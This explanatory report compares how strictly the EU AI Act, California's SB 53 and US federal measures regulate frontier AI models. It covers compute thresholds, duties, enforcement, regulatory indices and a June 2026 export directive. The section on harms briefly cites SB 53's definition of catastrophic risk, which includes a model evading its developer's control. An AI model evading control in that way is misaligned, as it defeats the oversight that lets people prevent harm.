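# How strict AI regulation is in the United States, the European Union and California

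## The three regimes and what is being compared

The European Union, California and the United States federal government use different kinds of law to regulate the most capable AI models. The EU has the AI Act, a long general statute with a chapter on large models. California has Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a short statute about the risk of catastrophe. The federal government has no general AI statute and relies on presidential orders, voluntary agreements with companies, and export law.

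Events in June 2026 fit badly with the order of strictness that description suggests, which puts the EU first, California second and the federal government last. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that let the federal government examine advanced models for up to a month before their release if the developer agreed. Ten days later, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the same administration directed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Neither the European Commission nor California had taken such a step. The federal government, which asked the least of developers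 at home and opposed state laws that asked for more, had used a trade power to impose the most drastic restriction of the three.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so lawmakers instead use the amount of arithmetic that goes into training, which a developer can calculate in advance. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOPs, while the EU's strictest tier starts at 10^25. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 of them, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Specialists sometimes confuse this total with the computer's speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank,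 defines FLOPs as operations per second.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt a state's AI rules by passing a statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order unless Congress has already granted the power. California's SB 53 similarly overrides any city or county rule adopted from 2025 onward on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a good, software or technology abroad, or to certain users, without a licence. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a deemed export. An export order can therefore apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco, and the June directive expressly included Anthropic's foreign employees.

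### The European Union: a law of the single market

The AI Act is a regulation, the EU's strongest form of legislation. *Article 113* makes it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so it binds companies without national parliaments having to pass it. According to European Sources Online, the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, negotiators from the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

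The EU's power over AI comes from its authority over its own market. It can set conditions for any company that wants to offer a model there, wherever the company is based, and punish those that break them. It has much less authority over security. Member states remain responsible for national security, and their own authorities decide on export licences under the EU's rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commission has no close equivalent of the power that the US government used in June 2026.

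The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. For systems, which are products built for some use, the European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. Below it are "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on loans. General-purpose models, which many of these products are built on, have their own chapter. National authorities share the supervision of systems, but the Commission alone supervises the models, through its AI Office. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the signed text of a law amending the Act, restates the Commission's exclusive authority over models and extends the Office's authority to most systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group.

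The two tracks apply from different dates. The chapter on models has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. That article took effect on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office also began to enforce the chapter, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Developers therefore had legal duties for a year before the Commission could fine them for breaches. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rules in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

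Reports that Europe has delayed its AI Act refer to the amending law, known as the AI Omnibus. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules on high-risk systems would have started to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators delayed these rules because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities that should supervise them. The legislators concluded that enforcing the original date would have raised costs without good cause.

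The new date for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring is 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay also exempts more systems, because a high-risk system that is on the market before its date stays outside the rules until its maker significantly changes the design. Public authorities that use such systems must still make them comply by August 2030. Companies whose generators of text, images, audio or video were on sale before 2 August 2026 got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the output. The Omnibus made the Act stricter on one point by adding a ninth ban, on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

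These delays give a bank that buys credit-scoring software more than a year of extra time to comply. They don't apply to the chapter on general-purpose models, which covers the frontier models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### California: a state statute about disclosure

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. It is a reduced successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, and it omits that bill's requirements that developers build in a way to shut a model down completely and undergo yearly outside audits.

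The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has a modest aim. According to its findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but some did so inconsistently, so reporting should be mandatory and standardized. A large developer must now publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties.

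California did not give itself the power to license, delay or withdraw a model. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before or at its release, but no official has to approve the report. The state also cannot run a system of export licences, because it controls no border and the US Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign commerce. SB 53 also defers to federal authority. It does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's own.

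SB 53 has applied to developers since 1 January 2026. The statute gives no starting date for their duties, but under California's ordinary rule a statute signed in September takes effect on the following 1 January, and National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) gives the same date. The only future date in the statute is 1 January 2027, which applies to public bodies. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must begin yearly reports then, and the Department of Technology must advise by that day on whether the definitions still fit. The plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

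### The federal government: orders, agreements and export law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can change quickly. President Biden's 2023 order made the safety of AI a federal concern, but on 23 January 2025 President Trump signed one entitled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Congress has not passed a statute to take the place of Biden's order. In 2025 state legislatures introduced about 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The administration wanted Congress to bar such state laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike the proposal from a larger bill. An executive order in December 2025 then pressured the states by other means, including the threat of withholding federal money.

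The second instrument is voluntary agreements with companies, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The White House came close to a firmer policy in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic limited the release of its model Mythos in April because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then spoke of a process in which future models would be released only after being proven safe. The order that Trump signed in June left participation voluntary.

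Export law is the US government's binding instrument. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the directive of 12 June (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and complied the same day. The EU and California differ from the US in procedure as much as in severity. The EU needed three years to pass its Act, and California needed two attempts to pass SB 53, but anyone can read the resulting duties in advance. By Anthropic's account, the June letter contained no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to its doing so without a statute that sets out clear and fair procedures.

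Unlike California, the federal government controls the border and can, through Congress, override state law. But no federal statute requires an American developer to publish a safety framework, submit a model for testing or report an accident.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Government | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US | President Biden signs an executive order on safe AI | CSIS |
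| 9 December 2023 | EU | Negotiators agree on the AI Act | European Sources Online |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force | Xinhua |
| September 2024 | California | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | CSIS |
| 23 January 2025 | US | President Trump signs the order on "removing barriers" | GW Regulatory Studies Center |
| 2 February 2025 | EU | The first eight bans apply | European Commission |
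| July 2025 | US | The Senate rejects a bar on state AI laws, 99 to 1 | GW Regulatory Studies Center |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | The chapter on models applies, without fines | ai-act-law.eu |
| 29 September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| 11 December 2025 | US | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | GW Regulatory Studies Center |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect | National Law Review |
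| 2 June 2026 | US | Trump signs the order on voluntary vetting | ABC News |
| 12 June 2026 | US | The export directive halts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 27 July 2026 | EU | The AI Omnibus enters into force | White & Case |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The AI Office begins to enforce the rules on models | Xinhua |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | The ninth ban applies; the extra time for marking AI output ends | European Union |

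### Five points of comparison

These regimes are easy to compare wrongly because each contains several kinds of rules. For instance, the GW Regulatory Studies Center judges a draft federal bill of June 2026 more onerous than EU law on one point, because the bill would require an independent assessment, while the EU lets manufacturers declare that their own products comply with the rules. But the bill covers frontier models, and the EU's self-declaration is part of its rules on high-risk systems. The center notes that general-purpose AI does not fit a framework designed for products. The bill also has no legal force unless Congress passes it. A sounder comparison would use rules that cover the same subject, such as models, and have the same legal status.

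Even then, a regime can be strict in one respect and lax in another. Five respects matter here:

- Coverage, meaning which models and which developers a rule reaches. CSIS finds that the EU regime takes in more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law.
- Duties, or what a developer has to do, from publishing a document to changing the model.
- Enforcement: who can investigate, what penalties they can impose, and whether they have done so.
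- The effect on research, including work at universities, the release of open models, and the position of foreign scientists inside American laboratories.
- The effect on trade. A rule may make entry harder for foreign suppliers, as conditions on a market can, or it may keep domestic technology from foreign customers, as export controls do.

The division of legal powers rules out some results of this comparison. California cannot have the strictest export rules because it has no power to make them. The federal government cannot have the strictest duties for developers until Congress passes a law, but it can stop a model from reaching foreign users within hours.

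## How the strictness of regulation is measured

Researchers have disagreed about the strictness of SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (*Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024) called it "arguably the strictest AI regulation". Lee-Makiyama and Lozano (*Empires of Exceptionalism*, a paper for the Brussels think tank ECIPE) judged it much narrower than the EU's AI Act and noted that no model of the time was large and expensive enough to be covered. Both readings are reasonable, because the bill would have demanded a lot from very few developers.

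The strictness of a rule has two parts, how much it requires of those it covers and how likely and severe the penalties are for breaking it. Economists have been measuring regulation numerically since the 1990s, mostly rules about competition and trade, and their methods can be applied to AI with some difficulty.

### From legal text to a number

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has published indicators of product market regulation (PMR) since 1998. They measure how much a country's rules restrict competition. *Product Market Regulation Indicators*, an OECD methodology note, explains how the organisation's staff produce them.

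National authorities fill in a long questionnaire and cite the law behind each answer. OECD staff check the answers, then give each one a value from 0, for the best international practice, to 6. One question is how many public and private bodies a person must contact to start a limited liability company. One body or none scores 0, two or three score 1.5, and eight or more score 6. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. Cutting the number from five to four doesn't change the score, while cutting it from four to three lowers the score by 1.5 points.

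Staff then average the answers into 15 indicators, and average those into six broader indicators, then two (state involvement in the economy, and barriers to entry), and finally one overall score. They use equal weights at nearly every step, but the groups of indicators differ in size, so some subjects count more than others. Public procurement is one of four indicators in its group and makes up 1/24 of the overall score, while the rules on consulting interested parties about new laws are one of two and make up 1/12.

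### Where the EU and the United States stand

The OECD scores each EU member state separately. The table follows the order of countries in the OECD's charts. The PMR rows come from the update presented in July 2024 (OECD, 2024). The other rows come from the edition of the Services Trade Restrictiveness Index (STRI) and its digital counterpart published in February 2026 (OECD, 2026).

| Indicator | What it measures | United States | EU members |
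|---|---|---|---|
| PMR, overall | Barriers to competition, from 0 to 6 | 35th of 47 | 22 of 26 have fewer barriers |
| PMR, digital markets | Rules that keep online markets competitive, from 0 to 6 | Worse than the OECD average | All 26 do better than the average |
| STRI, computer services | Obstacles to foreign suppliers, from 0 to 1 | 7th of 51 | 3 of 22 are more open |
| STRI, air transport | The same | 48th of 51 | All 22 are more open |
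| Digital STRI | Obstacles to digital services from abroad, from 0 to 1 | 14th of 129 | 2 of 22 are more open |

The United States has a more restrictive overall PMR score than Europe. In its note on the United States, the OECD attributes the poor score to high tariffs, barriers to foreign investment and burdensome licensing, among other things. Where states make the rules, the OECD uses New York law to represent the whole country, so California's statutes don't affect the score.

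The row on digital markets shows that a good score doesn't always mean few rules. The OECD gives credit for regulations that make large platforms treat their business users fairly. The EU scored better because it has such rules, while the United States had studied the problem but taken "no concrete steps" by January 2024. An index that treated every rule as a burden would have given the United States the better score.

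The STRI covers 22 service sectors. It counts limits on foreign ownership and on the movement of staff, discrimination against foreign companies, barriers to competition, and opaque procedures. The highest of the 51 national averages was 0.43, in the lower half of the scale, according to Manila Bulletin's *OECD flags Philippines as most restrictive services market, warns of competitiveness risks* (2026). A single reform can still change a sector's score considerably. In 2025 India raised the limit on foreign ownership of insurance companies from 74% to 100% and dropped a rule that most directors of foreign-invested insurers be Indian citizens living in India. Its insurance score fell from 0.55 to 0.45, and the OECD estimates that the change will cut the cost of trading insurance services by about a quarter.

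The digital index covers barriers that affect any service sold online. The most common barrier is a requirement to have some local presence, which 78 of the 129 countries impose. Some of those countries are also among the 46 that require companies to store certain data locally. A high score can also mean that a country lacks rules the OECD considers necessary, such as protection for personal data or intellectual property.

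Both trade indices mainly measure how hard it is for foreign suppliers to enter a market. The June directive to Anthropic instead kept an American service from foreign customers. A country could therefore score as very open on computer services while severely restricting its own AI exports.

### Classifying AI laws

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) applies a similar approach to AI law, but with ratings in words instead of numbers. Its researchers read five legal texts, interviewed people who had worked on them and independent experts, and settled differences between coders in regular meetings. They compared the texts on eleven points:

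- whether the law has been adopted, whether it is new or adapts older law, and how developed the country's other digital law is;
- whom it reaches, how the authorities enforce it, and what sanctions they have;
- how the law works in practice, through technical standards, audits and expert staff;
- how far it fits with international frameworks, and whether civil society and companies had a say in it;
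- whether it acts before harm occurs (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post), and whether it targets a technology or particular uses.

The five texts were the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, China's interim measures on generative AI, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, and a Brazilian bill. The researchers rated the AI Act high on ex ante requirements and medium on ex post remedies. They rated China's measures high on both, since providers must register and assess a model before release and then watch for misuse. Biden's order directly required only one thing of industry, that developers of very large models report on them, and it created no fines of its own. The researchers found the AI Act and the Brazilian bill the most comprehensive, because they cover both the underlying technology and sensitive uses such as hiring.

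The study leaves out American state laws, which it suggests for future work, so it can't show how strict California's regulation is. Only two of the five texts it covers were in force when it was published. President Trump had revoked the American executive order in January 2025, Canada's bill had stalled, and Brazil's was still before its lower house.

Coding a law in words also leaves room for inconsistency. In the entry on the AI Act, the row on third-party audits states that the Act does not explicitly mention them, but a later row quotes a provision requiring a "notified body" to carry out periodic audits. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states approve to check products, so these audits seem to fit the study's definition of a third-party audit. A yes-or-no score based on the row on third-party audits would have wrongly counted against the EU.

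Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital policy changes, classifies individual government actions rather than whole laws. Its entry on a US consultation about foreign trade barriers, which closed on 30 October 2025, records the policy area, the type of instrument, the branch of government and whether the action was national. Researchers can use such records to count federal and state actions separately, whereas a single score for the United States would combine them.

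### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose three invented regimes, A, B and C, each score from 0 to 10 on the five points of comparison, where 10 is the strictest. The scores are also invented and don't represent the EU, California or the United States.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Duties | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Effect on research | 2 | 5 | 9 |
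| Effect on trade | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| **Average of the five points** | **5.6** | **5.4** | **5.0** |
| **Average of the two groups** | **5.0** | **5.4** | **5.7** |

The simplest method weights the five points equally, and A comes out strictest. But three of the points describe what a government demands of developers, and only two describe the wider effects on research and trade. An analyst might reasonably give these two subjects equal weight by averaging the first three points, averaging the last two, and then taking the mean of the two results, much as the OECD does with its groups. With this method, C is the strictest and A the least strict.

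Both methods use equal weights, and neither is wrong. The ranking of two regimes stays the same under every choice of weights only if one scores at least as high as the other on every point. No regime in the example does, so publishing the five scores side by side is more informative than adding them up. A report that does give a total can calculate it with several sets of weights and state which rankings change.

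### Objections to the indices

The most common complaint about measures based on legal text is that they don't show what happens in practice. The OECD concedes that a country with competition-friendly laws that it never enforces will still get a good Product Market Regulation (PMR) score. It accepts this because its staff can check a statute, while businesses' opinions depend on local circumstances and are hard to compare across countries. It also includes a few questions about practice where reliable data exist, such as the percentage of consumers who changed electricity supplier in 2021.

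AI regulation can look stricter or milder on paper than it is in practice. The EU's rules on models looked stricter on paper during the year when they applied without fines. US regulation looks milder on paper. A score based on binding law leaves out CAISI's voluntary tests and the June directive, which was a letter to one company and not a new law.

Uncertainty is also a burden, and companies may find an unpredictable rule harder to deal with than a strict one. An index can measure some of this uncertainty. When Finland began to require licences for certain work by construction engineers and architects, the OECD recorded a new restriction and noted that the licence expires and that the authority has no deadline for a decision. An index of AI regulation could similarly record whether the government has to give reasons and how soon it must decide. By Anthropic's account, the June directive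 would score poorly on giving reasons. The chance that the rules themselves will change is harder to score. Biden's order lasted about fifteen months, and the AI Omnibus came only days before many of the rules it postponed were due to take effect.

A strict law may also achieve little. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano argue that existing law already covers most harmful uses of AI. For example, an insurer that discriminates by race breaks the law whether or not it used an algorithm. They also thought SB 1047 could mislead the public into believing that AI was under control, a concern that was one of Newsom's reasons for the veto. The argument about existing law is convincing for discrimination but weaker for catastrophic risk, where punishment comes too late. They note that a terrorist can't build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, however good the instructions are, but a cyberattack needs no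 such scarce material.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* also warns of false reassurance but draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the danger comes from governments that call voluntary guidelines "regulation". It also cites China, which has both demanding rules and leading AI companies, as evidence that strict regulation and innovation can coexist. This example refutes the claim that they never do, but it can't show whether Chinese companies would have done better or worse under lighter rules.

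Index builders answer these doubts by testing their scores against other evidence. An older OECD paper, *Product Market Regulation in the Non-Manufacturing Sectors of OECD Countries*, compares its indicators with other data on the same subject, calculates margins of error, and checks whether the scores are associated with differences in competition and economic performance. Independent indices can also produce similar broad findings. The World Bank and the World Trade Organization built an index of services trade for 68 economies, and *The Evolution of Services Trade Policy Since the Great Recession* (2020) reports that richer economies are more open on average. The OECD's index shows a similar pattern, with countries outside the organisation 55% more restrictive than its members in 2025.

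*Product market regulation and services productivity in the European Union* (2026), an OECD working paper, provides more direct evidence by examining what happens to European subsidiaries when their American parent companies become more productive. The subsidiaries usually become more productive too, but they gain less in countries and sectors with stricter PMR scores, and workers there move more slowly to the more productive firms. So scores based on legal text do track a real economic effect, in this case the cost of regulation. To judge whether an AI law is worth its cost, researchers would also have to estimate the harm it prevented. They have had little time to do so because SB 53 and the Commission's power to fine model developers both took effect in 2026.

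## Which models and developers each regime covers

The EU and California both use training computation to decide which developers they regulate, but the EU's thresholds are lower, and the European Commission can add models that fall below them. California also considers a developer's revenue. The US federal government has no general test and covers particular models through agreements and orders.

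### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies would struggle to apply that phrase to their own products, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a training threshold. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on a large body of data takes about that much computation. The Commission's estimates for eight models of roughly this size ranged from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 FLOPs.

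The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOPs only to transcribe speech is above the threshold but isn't general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A model below the threshold can still qualify as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

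Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is in the top tier, systemic risk, if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs. *Article 52* requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their use of computing power in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends.

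A company can contest the presumption in its notice, but it must supply the evidence and comply with the top tier's duties unless the Commission agrees. It can argue that its model is well behind the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of what the top tier requires.

For many large language models, the European Commission suggests estimating training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9×10^24 FLOPs, just under the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would take it over. A company must also count fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt or improve a model, and the computation it used to generate private training data, including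 data it threw away. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments. If it used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger "parent", it may also leave out the parent's training. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so the estimate for a model near the threshold could fall on either side.

### Smaller models and modified models

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOPs if it judges that the model matches the leading ones in ability or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A very widely used model might therefore qualify without being very large. The developer of a designated model can ask the Commission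 to reconsider only after six months and with new reasons.

Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. The Act doesn't specify when such a company takes on a developer's duties, but under the guidelines it does so if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOPs for a model with systemic risk. A company that takes on these duties has to document only its modification, but if the original was classed as a model with systemic risk, the modified model is too. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the one-third test for now.

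These rules apply to any model placed on the EU market. Under the guidelines, that includes a model that a company uses internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

### California's tests of computation and revenue

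California's threshold is ten times higher than that of the EU's top tier. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification. If a developer uses 9×10^25 operations on the original run and 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26, so the model is a frontier model. The statute doesn't mention the computation used to generate training data, which the EU includes.

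A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model, even if it never releases it. The company itself must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. If a company adds a little training to another developer's frontier model, the resulting model is above the threshold, but on the most natural reading the company isn't a frontier developer, because its own training used far too little computing power. California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

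A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. A small laboratory is therefore a large developer if a large technology company controls it, but not if the company has invested in it without gaining control.

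SB 53 imposes some duties on every frontier developer and others only on large ones, meaning those that pass the revenue test. CSIS incorrectly describes the law as covering only models whose developers pass that test.

| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
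| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers from retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk in the report on each model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns | No | Yes |

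The Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

### The federal government

No federal rule bases a developer's safety duties on how much computation it uses to train a model. Chip export rules set performance thresholds, but these apply to hardware.

California's threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which applied its reporting duty to models trained with more than that amount. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23. CSIS notes that most state bills still use the 10^26 figure. The order also influenced the EU's negotiators, who were working on their chapter about large models at around the same time.

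The federal government sets no threshold, so its coverage varies from case to case. The voluntary testing agreements cover the five companies that signed them, and the directive of June 2026 covered two named models. Developers have no published test for whether a future directive will cover their next model.

### Which harms count

SB 53 covers only "catastrophic risk", and the definition has two parts. The risk must be that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

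- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of the causes, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists them as alternatives. The statute also excludes information publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

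The EU defines systemic risk as risk from the most advanced AI capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale to products built on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of victims. The voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply, adds large-scale manipulation to the risks they should consider, according to CSIS.

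Both the EU's and California's laws cover the risk that a model attacks a hospital network without human supervision and causes $2 billion in damage. If hackers closely direct the model and cause the same damage, the attack probably falls outside California's definition because humans were overseeing it, but it could still fall within the EU's. If a model manipulates millions of voters and nobody is hurt, only the EU's definition could apply.

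California's minimum of 50 victims doesn't apply to every incident that developers must report. They must report any loss of control over a frontier model, or theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters), that kills or injures even one person. CSIS therefore exaggerates the difference when it contrasts the 50-victim minimum with the EU's list of serious incidents, which includes the death of one person. The EU's list is still wider, since it includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment.

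### Four invented developers

The four developers below are invented. All offer general-purpose language models in the EU and California, and none has affiliates. The fine-tuner adapts the giant's model.

| Developer | Training computation | Yearly revenue | EU | California | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 4×10^26 FLOPs | $20 billion | Top tier | Large frontier developer | No binding safety duties |
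| Start-up | 3×10^25 FLOPs | $40 million | Top tier, unless the Commission accepts its objections | Not covered | No binding safety duties |
| Low-revenue laboratory | 1.5×10^26 FLOPs | $80 million | Top tier | Frontier developer with lighter duties | No binding safety duties |
| Fine-tuner | 10^24 FLOPs added to the giant's model | $5 million | No duties as a model developer | Not covered | No binding safety duties |

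The regimes differ most over the start-up, which is in the same tier as the giant in the EU but has no duties under California's SB 53. It has a reasonable case for leaving the EU's top tier, since its model used less than a tenth of the giant's computation. The Commission would consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and how well it does on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The start-up's case gets easier to make as the leading models grow, because the legal test is relative to the most advanced models of the time.

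Revenue affects only the laboratory's duties, and only in California, since the EU's tiers don't depend on it. The laboratory has a model large enough to be a frontier model, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework in California because its revenue is too low. If the giant bought the laboratory, the giant's revenue would make the laboratory a large developer.

The fine-tuner's limit depends partly on what the giant discloses. The limit is normally a third of the giant's computation, or about 1.3×10^26 FLOPs, far more than the fine-tuner used. If the giant kept its figure secret and the fine-tuner couldn't estimate it, the limit would fall to 3.3×10^24 FLOPs, 40 times lower. The fine-tuner would still be below it. But another company that used 5×10^24 FLOPs would become the provider of a model with systemic risk, which wouldn't have happened if the giant had published its figure.

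The federal column is the same for all four, but as the June directive showed, the government can restrict a model without any threshold.

### How many models fall in each band

In the latest dated count, from May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26 FLOPs (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. It used estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. In an undated count, Epoch AI itself identified 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOPs, nearly twice CSIS's total of about 18. The two groups may have selected models differently.

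Either way, the true number is probably higher, because many companies don't reveal how much computation they use. Epoch can calculate the total when a company discloses a model's size and data, or its hardware and training time. Otherwise it has to infer the figure from the model's benchmark scores, and image and video models have no standard benchmarks for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* acknowledges that limited public information restricts its coverage. Models that companies use only internally are even harder to count.

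The list of three models above 10^26 FLOPs also looks too short. It leaves out Anthropic's Mythos, whose abilities alarmed the White House in April 2026. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOPs. It projected from past trends that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Either the May count leaves out most of these models, or companies have trained far fewer than the trend suggested. The count could also include models below the threshold, because estimates based on benchmark scores can be too high.

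If the projection is right, SB 53 will soon cover about as many models as Epoch has identified above the EU's threshold. California's coverage would then differ from the EU's mostly in having reached that level later.

An official list would be more reliable, because companies know their own figures. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

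### Computation as a measure of danger

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones it targeted, or more so. This is a serious objection to any computation threshold, because regulators can learn little from a model's training computation about what data it learned from or what tools it can use. More efficient methods also let developers get the same ability from less computation. CSIS mentions DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 at a reported cost of $6 million, although the experiments that led to it seem to have cost much more. Distillation makes the problem worse in the EU, because a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability, but its official total leaves out the large model's training. Neither the EU nor California counts the computation that a model uses to answer questions, which can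 also improve its results.

Training computation still has practical advantages. It is known in advance and reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable test at present. According to *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, however, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks.

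Supporters of thresholds reply that governments can update them. In the EU, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and it can do so without a new statute. The Commission has been slow to act. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOPs within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

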